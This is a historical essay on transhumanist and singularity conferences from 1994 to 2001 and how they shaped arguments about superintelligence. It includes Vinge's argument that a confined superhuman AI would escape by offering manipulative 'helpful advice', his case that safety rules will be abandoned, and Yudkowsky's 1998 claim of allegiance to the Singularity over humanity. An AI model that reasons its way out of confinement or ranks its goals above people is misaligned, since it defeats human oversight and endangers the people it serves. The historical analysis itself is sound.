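# Singularity and Transhumanist Conferences and Their Influence on the Superintelligence Debate

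## Transhumanism, the singularity and superintelligence before 1994

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, death and bounded intelligence. Beginning in 1994, transhumanists, futurists and computer scientists held conferences at which they discussed machines more intelligent than people as a practical prospect. Most of their ideas predated these conferences. The biologist Julian Huxley appears to have been the first to use the word "transhumanism", in 1957, as a name for the belief that humanity can transcend itself (Bostrom, 2005, *A History of Transhumanist Thought*). In the 1920s, the British scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal had already written about controlling human genetics and about bionic implants. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, also took part in the history he describes, co-founding the World Transhumanist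 Association in 1998.

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. An intelligence explosion is a feedback process in which an AI improves its own design and the improved AI then does the same. The singularity is the supposed point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future change faster than people can predict. Many writers use the last two terms interchangeably. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Anna Salamon and colleagues, treats "singularity" as simply a later name for the intelligence explosion, although a feedback process is different from a limit on foresight. Yudkowsky, a founder in 2000 of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013), elsewhere distinguished three senses of "singularity".

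Several other terms date mostly from the conference years. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. It is called "hard" if it takes days or months and "soft" if it takes years or decades. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A singularitarian believes that a singularity through superintelligence is possible and desirable, and works to bring it about safely. "Friendly AI" is Yudkowsky's term for a superintelligence designed so that its goals stay good for humanity.

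### Good's argument of 1965

*AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments (Muehlhauser, 2012), quotes Alan Turing in 1951 as expecting thinking machines to outstrip people quickly and at some stage to take control. Nobody had yet set out a mechanism for this. The British statistician I. J. Good did so later, and Muehlhauser finds the mechanism already in a text of 1959, along with the point that such a machine would need human-friendly goals. The best-known version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. Good's note, reproduced in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*, says he based the paper on talks at a Los Angeles conference on "biocommunications" in October 1962 and at a gathering of electrical engineers the following January.

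Laid out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine is a better designer of machines than any person.
4. People, the weaker designers, managed to build the ultraintelligent machine. The machine, a stronger designer, can therefore build something better than itself.
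5. The same reasoning applies to the better machine, and to its successor, and human intelligence falls far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. His argument depends on how the machine compares with its designers as a designer, but he did not spell out that comparison. Surpassing people at design is enough for one improvement, but an explosion requires further improvements of a useful size. If the first redesign raises ability by 10 per cent of the original level and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never reaches 20 per cent, however many generations follow. If instead the gains hold steady and each generation takes half as long as the last, the result is a runaway. Good's premises therefore do not justify his claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

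The argument is also conditional, since it concerns what happens once the machine exists and gives no reason to expect one soon. Good separately predicted that someone would more likely than not build the machine within the twentieth century. That forecast failed, but its failure does not affect the conditional argument.

Good had mixed views of the prospect. The paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early. But he added that his remark about the last invention holds only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote the remark often leave out this proviso, as Bostrom's history does when it quotes the passage about the intelligence explosion.

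### Vinge at VISION-21

In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technology and an approaching "essential singularity", beyond which human affairs could not continue as people know them. Von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary progress going very fast. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and computer scientist at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, used "singularity" more narrowly, tying it to superhuman intelligence. He first published the idea in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, according to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. Ten years later he set it out in full in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper he wrote for a symposium of aerospace engineers.

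The VISION-21 symposium took place on 30 and 31 March 1993 at a Holiday Inn in Westlake, Ohio. The NASA Lewis Research Center in Cleveland and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored it. A volunteer group of Lewis scientists and engineers organised it to make room for far-off ideas that they had no time for in their everyday engineering. *Announcement and CFP : Vision-21 Symposium* (Schilling, 1992) had advertised it on internet newsgroups for computer graphics and robotics, promising talks on cyberspace and its uses in space propulsion, power and communication. The attendee list in NASA's proceedings, *Vision-21* (1993), has 75 names, 35 of them from Lewis and none with a transhumanist organisation as an affiliation.

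Vinge told this audience that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He saw four routes:

- computers that "wake up" and are superhumanly intelligent
- large computer networks that do so together with their users
- links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman
- biological improvement of the human intellect

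Every route to superhuman intelligence except the biological one depended largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his forecast on the steady growth of computing power. AI enthusiasts had been promising results "within thirty years" for thirty years, so he gave specific years, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge expected a runaway increase in intelligence for much the same reason as Good, but added an analogy from evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" experiments in their heads. He argued that minds able to run such experiments faster still would outpace people in the same way, and would build their own successors at ever shorter intervals.

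Vinge allowed that the singularity might never happen. Most participants at an August 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines Corporation, a maker of parallel computers, had accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, in which case 1992 machines might be ten orders of magnitude short of the brain. If the minority was right, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s and no machine ever to wake up. He thus named a sign that would count against his prediction, which most forecasters of the period did not.

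Vinge was pessimistic about safety. Eric Drexler, a nanotechnology theorist, had argued that people could safely use the results of superhuman machines by physically confining the machines or binding them with rules. Vinge answered both proposals. Against confinement, he asked his audience to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than the prisoner. A year of the prisoner's thought would take about half a minute of the masters' time, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to freedom. He considered this the easy case, a mind like ours running faster, which he called weak superhumanity. Strong superhumanity would differ in kind, as a human mind differs from a dog's, which would not gain human insight however fast it ran.

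He argued against built-in rules on the grounds that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and that people competing with each other would favour the unrestricted one.

The prisoner story rests on an intuition about cleverness and time. It doesn't settle how tightly the guards could restrict communication, and nobody in 1993 had a system to test it with. The point about rules is more definite, but it assumes that developers cannot all agree to accept the same handicap. Vinge defended that assumption. Even if every government feared the outcome, he thought, each advance had so much economic and military value that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got there first. His case against rules therefore depends on his case that nobody can prevent the singularity. He still left some room for choice, since people set the initial conditions,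 as a small push sets off an avalanche, but he admitted he did not know which push was the right one.

He had hoped that "intelligence amplification", his name for improving people through networks and interfaces, would be the safe approach. It looked easier than pure AI because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. In the end he recommended it only as an additional option, because it might create a sinister elite, and an AI built from scratch might be gentler than a human mind shaped by millions of years of competition.

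The engineers' response was mild, as far as the proceedings record it. In Vinge's discussion session, a sculptor talked about modelling software and others talked about public access to the internet. The closing panel was livelier. Its moderator, Geoffrey Landis, asked how an intelligent being could design something more intelligent than itself, the step Good had left out. Vinge replied that "design" would have to mean something less than full understanding, and that programmers already used tools to generate candidate solutions and kept the ones that worked. Moravec added that the best robotics programs of the day learned thousands of their own settings, where programmers had once tuned a few by hand.

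When Landis asked what such machines would live for, Moravec said they would compete with one another. People would be "out of the game", kept in retirement by taxes on fully automated companies. Myron Krueger, a pioneer of virtual reality, suspected that computers would simply cooperate and stagnate unless someone programmed them to compete. Vinge thought the makers of the first successful robots would probably have a motive to do so. Carol Stoker, a NASA planetary scientist, raised a more basic objection. She asked whether people wanted to end up in a world where, within fifty years, they had built machines that put them out of business. Krueger replied that people had got over losing to the ox at strength and to the calculator at arithmetic, but he did not say what they would have left once machines were better at everything.

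### The groups that already existed

Members of several small organisations would have found these ideas familiar when NASA's engineers were hearing them for the first time. The oldest of these organisations were the cryonics groups, which freeze people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Robert Ettinger launched the idea in a book that Bostrom dates to 1962. Two early organisations went bankrupt and let their patients thaw, which did lasting harm to the reputation of cryonics. The Alcor Life Extension Foundation (1972) and the Cryonics Institute (1976) survived. Members of cryonics groups had a personal stake in very advanced technology because their revival depended on it.

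Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) described machines that would build things atom by atom, and gave cryonicists an idea of how a frozen body might be repaired. That year he and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to prepare the world for nanotechnology and work for its safe introduction. No other group active before 1994 was as plainly concerned with managing a dangerous technology before anyone had built it. A circle also formed around the futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030. He taught at the New School for Social Research in New York in the 1960s and used "transhuman" for people in transition to a posthuman condition.

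These groups had little to do with one another until the Extropy Institute drew many of their members together. Max More, a philosophy graduate who had moved from Britain to California, started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 with Tom Bell, who wrote as Tom Morrow. The word "extropy" was meant as the opposite of entropy. In *The Principles of Extropy*, Cordeiro gives More's definition of it as a measure of a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. Cordeiro concedes that the term is a metaphor with no rigorous scientific meaning. Extropianism, the philosophy built on it, was an optimistic and mostly libertarian branch of transhumanism. Its early principles included "boundless expansion" and "spontaneous order", or order that arises without central direction. More later replaced "spontaneous order" with "open society" as he moved away from libertarianism.

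The Extropy Institute's founding date is uncertain. José Luis Cordeiro, a former director, puts it in 1990, and Bostrom in 1992. The date of its mailing list is not in doubt. More (1997), in *Extropy Institute information*, dates the list to 1991 and calls it the institute's most popular service. He described the institute as a networking organisation open to anyone who shared its goals, not just professional scientists or philosophers. The Extro conferences began in 1994 as a further service to the network, whose members had already been arguing by e-mail for three years.

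### Four ways a meeting can affect a debate

That order of events makes it harder to credit the conferences with what followed. People who travel to hear about superintelligence are usually already interested in it, and many would have come across the arguments and met each other anyway. A meeting can still make a difference in at least four ways, each of which leaves different evidence.

A conference can spread arguments. The evidence would be people who repeat, cite or answer a claim they got from the meeting or its proceedings. VISION-21 did this fairly well, mainly through print. Vinge wrote his paper for the symposium, NASA published it, and *Whole Earth Review* ran a slightly changed version in its Winter 1993 issue. In September 1998 Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) spent about two weeks debating Vinge's singularity on the Extropians list, and Vinge took part. The 75 people in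 Westlake were a small part of the paper's readers, and Vinge had already been publishing on the subject for a decade, so the symposium's contribution was to give him an occasion to write the paper. Bostrom similarly thinks the Extropy Institute's mailing list was perhaps more important than its conferences.

Meetings also introduce people who later act together. The evidence for this would be two people who first met at the event and went on to found an organisation, write a paper or hire one another, preferably supported by letters or recollections from both. Shared attendance is weak evidence in a circle this small. Marc Millis, one of the Vision-21 group, wrote in the proceedings that the group's work had led to informal collaborations at Lewis, but that he could not yet trace any breakthrough to them.

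Influence on funding is easier to check because gifts and investments have dates and amounts. The evidence is strongest when a donor had no earlier contact with the recipient and names the conference as the reason for giving. A donor who was already giving before attending is evidence of influence in the opposite direction.

Press attention and academic respect are the kinds of influence that are easiest to claim and hardest to attribute to one event. Articles that name the meeting are some evidence. Stronger evidence would be established researchers who had avoided the subject but spoke, published or supervised students on it afterwards. Vinge's paper is an early example of a modest gain in respectability, because it carried NASA's name. But NASA also printed a proposal for colonising the Milky Way, so its sponsorship did not mean that it endorsed the paper's conclusions.

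## 1994 to 1999: the first transhumanist conferences, in California and Europe

The Extropy Institute held its first conference, Extro 1, at the Sheraton hotel in Sunnyvale, California, on 30 April and 1 May 1994. *Conferences & Summits*, the institute's archive of programmes, gives the opening date as 20 April, but this is almost certainly a typing error, since the programme has far too few sessions to fill twelve days. Whitaker (1994), in *Pre-Extro I conference party 29 April 94*, invited participants to a potluck at his house on the Friday and told them the conference would start early the next morning. He also called it the "first annual" Extropians conference, which counts against the claim that the series began in 1992. That claim may stem from the founding of the institute, which Bostrom dates to 1992.

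Three more conferences followed in the 1990s, in Santa Monica in June 1995, San Jose in August 1997 and Berkeley in August 1999. Max More, the institute's president, gave the opening address in 1994, 1995 and 1997 and the keynote in 1999. The other keynote speakers were better known. Hans Moravec spoke in 1994 on "The Age of Robots", a year after telling NASA's engineers that robots would leave people "out of the game". Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of AI research, spoke in 1995 on "Why Freud was the First Good AI Theorist". Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology theorist, gave the 1997 after-dinner speech, "How to be Cautious and Conservative".

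### How much of the programme was about AI

The table below counts the keynotes, talks, panels and presentations in the archived programmes and sorts them by title. It leaves out welcomes, closing remarks and an awards ceremony.

| Conference | Keynote speaker | Items | AI | Ageing, life extension and cryonics | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extro 1, Sunnyvale, 1994 | Moravec | 10 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
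| Extro 2, Santa Monica, 1995 | Minsky | 13 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Extro 3, San Jose, 1997 | Drexler | 15 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Extro 4, Berkeley, 1999 | More | 18 | 0 | 8 | 1 |

On this count, 3 of the 56 items were plainly about AI, against 18 about ageing, life extension and cryonics. Titles are only a rough guide, and four more items may also have been about AI: a talk on a neural network simulator in 1994, one by the fuzzy-logic researcher Bart Kosko in 1995, one on cyborgs and software agents in 1997, and Vernor Vinge's "The Near and the Far" in 1999. Including all four would raise AI's share to one in eight. Two of the three clear cases were keynotes, so counting items understates AI's prominence. The remaining items covered subjects such as patents, art, gender, investing and prediction markets.

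The figure for Extro 4 leaves out the panel "Convergent or Divergent Super-Intelligence", which probably belongs to Extro 5 in 2001. The archive lists it under both conferences, with the same four speakers. Extro 4 had the theme "Biotech Futures", and the Extropy Institute sorted its sessions into life extension, genetic engineering and the transhumanist movement. A *Wired* article that Owen (1999) quoted on the Extropians mailing list also described Extro 4 as devoted to life extension and to what genetics and medicine might bring. Extro 5 had another panel on superintelligence, and the Singularity Institute was one of its sponsors. The four speakers may have held their panel at both conferences, but there is no other evidence of this in the record.

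The archive lists no sponsors for the first four conferences, and fees probably covered much of the cost. *EXTRO conference on the future* (More, 1997) advertised full tickets to Extro 3, including the banquet, at $170 to $205 for members and $195 to $230 for others, with lower rates for students. More expected over 200 people. Two hundred tickets at the early member price of $170 would have brought in $34,000, and the institute had to pay for the banquet out of that. This was far too little to finance research, so any effect of the early conferences on AI had to come from what people heard and whom they met.

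### "AI Onset: Continuity or Singularity?"

The best opportunity for that was a panel on the second day of Extro 3, 10 August 1997. In his first announcement of the conference, in April, More (1997) provisionally titled it "AI: Speed of Development". By June it had its more specific title, and More (1997), in *EXTRO 3*, reported that Minsky had agreed to chair it if he could come. The other panellists were Carl Feynman, a computer scientist; Robin Hanson, an economist; Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnologist at the Xerox PARC laboratory; and Peter Voss, an entrepreneur. The question in the title was whether machines would pass human ability gradually, with the rest of the economy keeping pace, or suddenly.

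The main surviving record of the discussion is a paragraph by Darren Reynolds, a salesman from England who posted his impressions to the mailing list the same night. Reynolds (1997), in *EXTRO-3*, put the paragraph under the heading "AI Researchers Make No Progress (again)" and summarized the main message as "We're not getting anywhere". He seems to have meant AI research, which had fallen short of researchers' forecasts for decades.

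Minsky nevertheless argued that the singularity would come once a machine could design a better machine "with similar properties to itself" faster than people could. The new machine needs similar properties so that it can design a successor in turn. A machine that designs only better calculators would produce one generation and stop. Minsky's condition is easier to meet than I. J. Good's, since the machine does not have to surpass people at every intellectual activity. Like Good's, it doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion, because each generation could take longer to design than the one before.

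Hanson disagreed with Minsky, though Reynolds did not record why. Reynolds thought the moment could hardly be far off, because computers already did most of the work of designing and building computers. That observation can also support the opposite conclusion. If software had taken over most of chip design by 1997 and no singularity had followed, then speeding up most of the work is not enough, and the part that people still do is what matters. Merkle proposed solving the problem with nanotechnology, but Reynolds could not tell whether he was joking.

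Reynolds reported nothing that Feynman or Voss said, and other participants who wrote about the weekend said little about the panel. Bishop (1997), in *my EXTRO 3 perspective*, left out most of the talks and listed the people he met. He had lunch with Drexler, Merkle and Feynman on the first day, and Merkle told him that the Foresight Institute's next conference had accepted his paper. His highlights included Minsky and Drexler getting bracelets from Alcor, the cryonics organisation, "after years of prodding from friends". More (1997), replying to Reynolds on the list, also called the two men's cryonics arrangements a highlight.

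Nobody in these accounts of Extro 3 changed his mind about AI. The clearest results of the conference were some introductions and two men's announcements about cryonics, and friends had already been trying to persuade both men for years.

### Hanson's debate of 1998

Hanson tried again a year later, in writing. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998), he complained that conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that nobody examined any one claim for long. So he invited 34 people to comment on the writings of a single author, Vinge, in no more than 1,500 words (Hanson, 1998, *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*). Thirteen accepted, Vinge answered each of them, and the argument then moved to the Extropians mailing list for two weeks in September. Good, Minsky, Moravec and Drexler were invited, but none of them wrote a comment. Those who did were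 mostly regulars of the mailing list, with a few science fiction writers. Their contributions, in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (Benford, Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 1998), contain more careful argument about superintelligence than anything in the records of the four Extro conferences.

The central dispute was over speed. Hanson illustrated the reasoning behind an explosion with an engineer trying to make itself 1 per cent smarter. Suppose the first 1 per cent takes a year, and each gain lets the engineer do all its mental work 1 per cent faster. If every step is equally hard, the second takes 1/1.01 of a year and the third 1/1.01² of a year. Infinitely many steps would take 101 years in total, at which point intelligence would be infinite. This result depends on the steps staying equally hard. If each step takes 1 per cent more work than the last, every step lasts a year and intelligence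 grows at a steady 1 per cent a year. If each takes 2 per cent more work, growth slows.

Hanson thought the steps would get harder, because people make the easy improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and the benefit of further schooling eventually falls. Factory workers improve with practice, but more and more slowly. Average IQ scores had risen for a century without accelerating. Computer aids had made chip designers much more capable, yet Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, had not sped up. He also argued from economics that a one-off increase in thinking speed lowers the cost of some kinds of production and so raises output once, but does not by itself make output grow faster afterwards.

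These examples show that improvement often gets harder. They are weaker evidence about a machine that improves itself, because human brains did the work in each case, and nobody was redesigning those brains. On the mailing list, Hal Finney suggested that computers had perhaps been too small a part of the world's total thinking to matter yet. If they came to exceed human brainpower a billion times over, with comparable problem-solving methods, problem-solving might increase by a similar factor. Hanson replied that even if computing power drove the whole economy, the economy would double about every two years, and he doubted that this was fast enough for what Vinge had in mind. It would still be dramatic compared with the modern world economy, whose doubling time Bostrom puts at about fifteen years.

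More, the chief organiser of the Extro conferences, agreed with Hanson. He had no doubt that somebody would build human-level AI, but he saw no reason for it to lead quickly to something much greater. Humans already had that level of intelligence, and cognitive scientists had not managed to improve on it. He argued that even a greatly superior mind would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and companies. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity gains began to appear. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". His point about human intelligence works best against a single human-level machine. He conceded that millions of very fast ones working together would make impressively rapid progress, though still without a sharp break.

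Alexander Chislenko, who had spoken at Extro 3, warned against relying on the graphs behind such forecasts. He wrote that people had extrapolated population and then energy use, and both curves had slowed. They had then turned to expansion into space, but dropped it for computer memory and speed before it could slow too. He wrote that more hardware without better designs would give the world "a lot of very fast insects". Sandberg, then a neuroscience student in Sweden, questioned whether one group could use a new technology to dominate everyone else. He pointed out that the United States had been first with nuclear weapons and still could not stop others from building them. A group that wanted to get far ahead on its own would need specialists in every field, so he guessed that the smallest self-sufficient group was somewhere between a small nation and the whole world economy.

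Two of the youngest commentators disagreed about what a superintelligence would want. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute two years later, announced that "my first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity". His reasoning ran as follows:

1. Nobody yet knows what is ultimately good.
2. A superintelligence would be better than people at finding out, and better at acting on the answer.
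3. So the best interim goal is to create one.

If it then exterminated people, it would have reasons that clever enough people would accept. He thought it dangerous to give an AI fixed goals such as serving humans, because words like "serve" and "humans" might come to mean something else to the machine. He acknowledged that his argument assumes moral questions have true answers, and that if they don't, he "could be suicidally wrong".

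Bostrom denied that greater intelligence would make a machine good. A superintelligence need not have a human psychology, so there was no reason to expect it to rebel against its original goals and choose worthier ones. Its only goal might be to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible. Bostrom was still fairly optimistic, because he thought the machine would keep the values its makers gave it. The future would then depend on who the makers were and what they wanted, and only a serious mistake could produce values that nobody intended. He did not discuss how easy such a mistake would be. If he was right about goals, Yudkowsky's second step fails, because a machine can know what people call good without pursuing it. Both men were already writing for the same mailing list, so they did not need a conference to have this argument.

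Vinge conceded some points and reduced his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for some years, and that it would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable" than any before. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, took this to mean that Vinge no longer meant "unknowable" literally. Vinge still expected a very fast transition, though he said a slow one would be "ever so much safer". He also described two states racing to superintelligence, each spying on the other and each believing that the first to arrive wins for good. In the last hours they take enormous chances, and he thought this could end in human extinction.

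He again named signs to watch for. His main doubt was that software might not keep up with hardware, in which case large systems would keep failing however fast chips became. If programmers continued to specify everything in advance, he would bet on stagnation. If the most powerful systems came from methods closer to biology, and people began to describe them as they describe animals, he thought the singularity was likelier. He gave this ten or fifteen years. Large neural networks, which developers train on data instead of writing explicit rules, fit this description rather well, though that suggests only that AI will advance far, not that it will improve explosively. When asked to bet in September 1998, he ranked a very hard takeoff first and no singularity second.

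Hanson was disappointed and gave up on 16 September, writing "O.K. Uncle". He had assumed that Vinge had a definite theory that others could test, but concluded that by "singularity" Vinge meant little more than that big changes would come with superhuman minds. That conclusion seems harsh, because the exchange had done much to separate the questions of speed, predictability and goals.

### Bostrom's date for superintelligence

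Bostrom published his own estimate that year in a journal paper. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* set out a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century, or by about 2033. He put the brain's processing power at roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second, based on about 10¹¹ neurons, each with some 5,000 connections carrying about 100 signals a second at five bits a signal. Moravec had arrived at only 10¹⁴ by comparing the retina with image-processing programs. If Moore's law held, computers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024.

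For the software, Bostrom proposed imitating the brain with large neural networks that would learn from experience and have an overall structure based on neuroscience. He thought superintelligence would follow soon after human-level AI, because hardware would keep getting faster and a machine's skills can be copied.

The fastest supercomputers passed both marks within the dates he gave. No human-level mind appeared when they did, so the argument now depends more on software, where he had much less to measure. Chislenko's joke about fast insects is an objection to the step from faster hardware to human-level intelligence. The paper differs from Vinge's mainly in showing its arithmetic, so a reader who disagrees can say which number is wrong.

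### Pony-tails and handshakes

Few newspaper readers would have come across such arguments, and their picture of the extropians came largely from two articles. One was Ed Regis's "Meet the Extropians", published in *Wired* in October 1994, five months after Extro 1. Bostrom and *The Politics of Transhumanism*, a paper on the movement's political origins, both quote its passage in which More explains that he changed his name from Max O'Connor because the new one would remind him "always to improve, never to be static".

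In March 1995 the British newspaper *The Observer* put the group on the cover of its magazine. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995) described a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult" with its own greeting, its own vocabulary and a handshake that ended in a leap towards the stars. The institute was an office upstairs in More's flat in Marina del Rey. It had about 360 paying members, and another 500 people followed its mailing list. More admitted that it was just scraping by.

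McClellan was mocking but not dismissive. He found More calm and hard to argue with, and he remarked that scientists in respectable American laboratories were also discussing cryonics, nanotechnology and uploading minds into computers. He did not mention the Extro conferences or the possibility that machines might become cleverer than people and escape human control. He had gone to a members' meeting in a private flat, and wrote that the group's real meeting place was the mailing list. McClellan (1995) told the same story a week later in *Up, up and away*, published in *The Ottawa Citizen*.

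The reputation persisted, and Moss (1998) pointed out on the list that a *Wired* feature on wearable computers had called extropians the "dark side". Such coverage attracted some curious readers but gave established AI researchers no reason to come to a conference.

### The World Transhumanist Association

Bostrom and David Pearce, a British utilitarian philosopher, founded the World Transhumanist Association (WTA) in early 1998, partly to address this problem. Bostrom writes that they wanted an organization for transhumanists of all political views. They also wanted to develop a more mature and academically respectable transhumanism, free of the "cultishness" that critics had seen in some earlier gatherings.

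Extropianism and Pearce's project differed politically. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* listed Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged* and David Friedman's case for a society without government among ten basic books, and said that enforced equality of outcome leads to stagnation. More had suggested to *The Observer* that private owners of the air and the oceans would look after them better. The Extropy Institute presented Extro 3 as a stand against "Luddites", postmodernists, fundamentalists and extreme environmentalists. Pearce's project, by contrast, was to end the suffering of people and animals through drugs and genetic engineering, a goal that both libertarians and socialists could support.

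The WTA began with two documents: a long list of frequently asked questions, which Bostrom wrote with comments from more than fifty people, and the Transhumanist Declaration, a short consensus statement. The Declaration claimed that people who wish to use technology to extend their abilities have a moral right to do so, and it called for moral concern for all sentient beings, including artificial minds. It warned against needless bans on technology and against a disaster or war involving advanced technology that might wipe out intelligent life. It supported no party or political programme. Readers can easily confuse it with *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998), which appeared the same year with the subtitle "A Transhumanist Declaration". More's text defines extropianism as one "brand" of transhumanism, a description the WTA could accept.

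The WTA had an online academic journal, the *Journal of Transhumanism*, later renamed the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. The two organisations stayed on civil terms. Max More contributed to the WTA's FAQ, and at Extro 4 he joined Bostrom, Sandberg and Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute on a panel about the movement around the world.

### TransVision, from a Dutch hotel to Yale

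The WTA's conferences began as a weekend for people who mostly knew each other only by email. Transcedo, a Dutch transhumanist society, held the first TransVision on 5 to 7 June 1998 in a hotel in Weesp, near Amsterdam. *TransVision '98* (Staring, 1998) listed nine single rooms and nine doubles, enough for 27 people, at $125 to $150 for two nights with meals. Day visitors paid $50.

In *Transvision '98*, Kamphuis (1998) describes recognising Sandberg from a picture and meeting others he had often corresponded with but never seen. An elderly hotel guest asked the group whether they were a religious cult. Bostrom then opened his talk on the new World Transhumanist Association (WTA) by asking everyone to close their eyes, remember the best moment of their lives and imagine a far better future that lasted for ever. Kamphuis called the exercise rather "cultish" but found the image compelling.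 Afterwards Bostrom explained why he had founded the WTA and how it would relate to the national groups.

The other talks were about motivation, cryonics and making new technology acceptable. The participants agreed to help start groups in Germany, France and Belgium, produce press kits in several languages, look for steadier funding and meet again. They next met in Stockholm from 4 to 6 June 1999, in a former prison converted into a conference hotel. Sandberg (1999), in *Transhumanists go to jail!*, counted participants from seven countries, including South Africa. He spoke on intelligence amplification, and Bostrom on how to debate bioethics. Alexander Bard, a Swedish critic, told them that transhumanism might do better as a social network than as a philosophy. Sandberg seems to have partly agreed, since he wrote that the real TransVision was the conversation between the seminars.

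Neither programme had a talk on superintelligence, although Bostrom had just written a paper on it and attended both conferences. In these years he argued about AI in print and on mailing lists, and used the meetings to build an organisation. They served that purpose well, because the movement's few hundred members were scattered over several countries and a weekend together helped them find out who would do the work.

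TransVision moved to London in 2000 and Berlin in 2001. That year Bostrom, then teaching at Yale, met James Hughes, a sociologist, and Mark Walker, a philosopher who edited the journal. The association, until then a loose network, adopted a constitution and registered as a non-profit, with Hughes, its secretary, doing much of the organising. By 2005 it had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries, according to Bostrom. The conferences moved to universities, first Yale in 2003 and Toronto in 2004 and then, after a year in Caracas, Helsinki in August 2006. The TV06 Organizing Committee (2006) chose "Emerging Technologies of Human Enhancement" as the Helsinki theme. Its international members included Bostrom, by then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and Bruce Klein, who handled publicity for Novamente, an AI company. The 2007 conference took place in Chicago, and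 organisers were still using the TransVision name after 2018.

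## 2000 and 2001: the dangers of superintelligence reach the programme

Speakers at the conferences of the 1990s had mostly argued about whether machines would overtake people, and how fast, and had spent far less time on what might go wrong. In 1999 Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil each published a book predicting that computers would surpass people within the coming century, and newspapers reviewed them seriously. Over the next two years the dangers became a separate topic of discussion, first at a university and then at meetings of the Foresight Institute and the Extropy Institute.

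### Hofstadter's symposium at Stanford

Douglas Hofstadter, the Indiana University cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, organised a symposium at Stanford on 1 April 2000 called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" The computer pioneer Engelbart passed on the announcement in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special* (2000). It called the scenarios in the two books "surrealistic" but insisted that their authors were not crackpots. Stanford's departments of computer science and philosophy were among the sponsors, and admission was free. According to an eyewitness report, the Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), between 700 and 800 people came, and some had to watch by video in a second room.

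The main speakers were Kurzweil, Moravec, Bill Joy and John Holland. Joy was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Holland had invented genetic algorithms, which improve candidate solutions by a process modelled on evolution. The panel also included the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, the *Wired* editor Kevin Kelly, the radio astronomer Frank Drake and John Koza, the inventor of genetic programming, which applies Holland's approach to whole computer programs. Moravec, Merkle and Kelly had all spoken at Extro conferences, but all three were well known elsewhere, and Hofstadter was responding to the two books.

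He had invited nobody who denied that machines could think. *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, a report on the technology news site Slashdot, says he admitted that the panel included no serious naysayers, and the Ceptual Institute's reporter heard him say he had stacked the deck. He wanted to discuss what such machines would mean for people, and a debate over whether they were possible would have taken up the afternoon. Because he chose the panel this way, its agreement that machines could think is not evidence that they can.

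The panellists did disagree about how long it would take. Kurzweil argued that the shrinking transistor was the latest in a series of technologies, after mechanical calculators and vacuum tubes, and that a new one had always appeared as the old one reached its limits. According to Craig Kaplan's notes in the Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls* (2000), Kurzweil expected that, by 2050, $1,000 would buy as much computing power as all human brains combined. He thought the software would come from scanning a brain and copying how it works.

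Holland replied that software had not followed Moore's law. His example was the board game Go, which has vastly more possible positions than chess. A few extra rows on the board would cancel out years of growth in computer speed. He said that forecasts thirty years ahead had always failed unless a strong theory supported them, and that nobody had a strong theory of intelligence. In 2016, a program beat one of the world's best Go players. It relied on neural networks that had learned which moves were worth considering, so Holland was right that faster chips alone would not be enough, but he seems to have been too pessimistic about how long the better methods would take.

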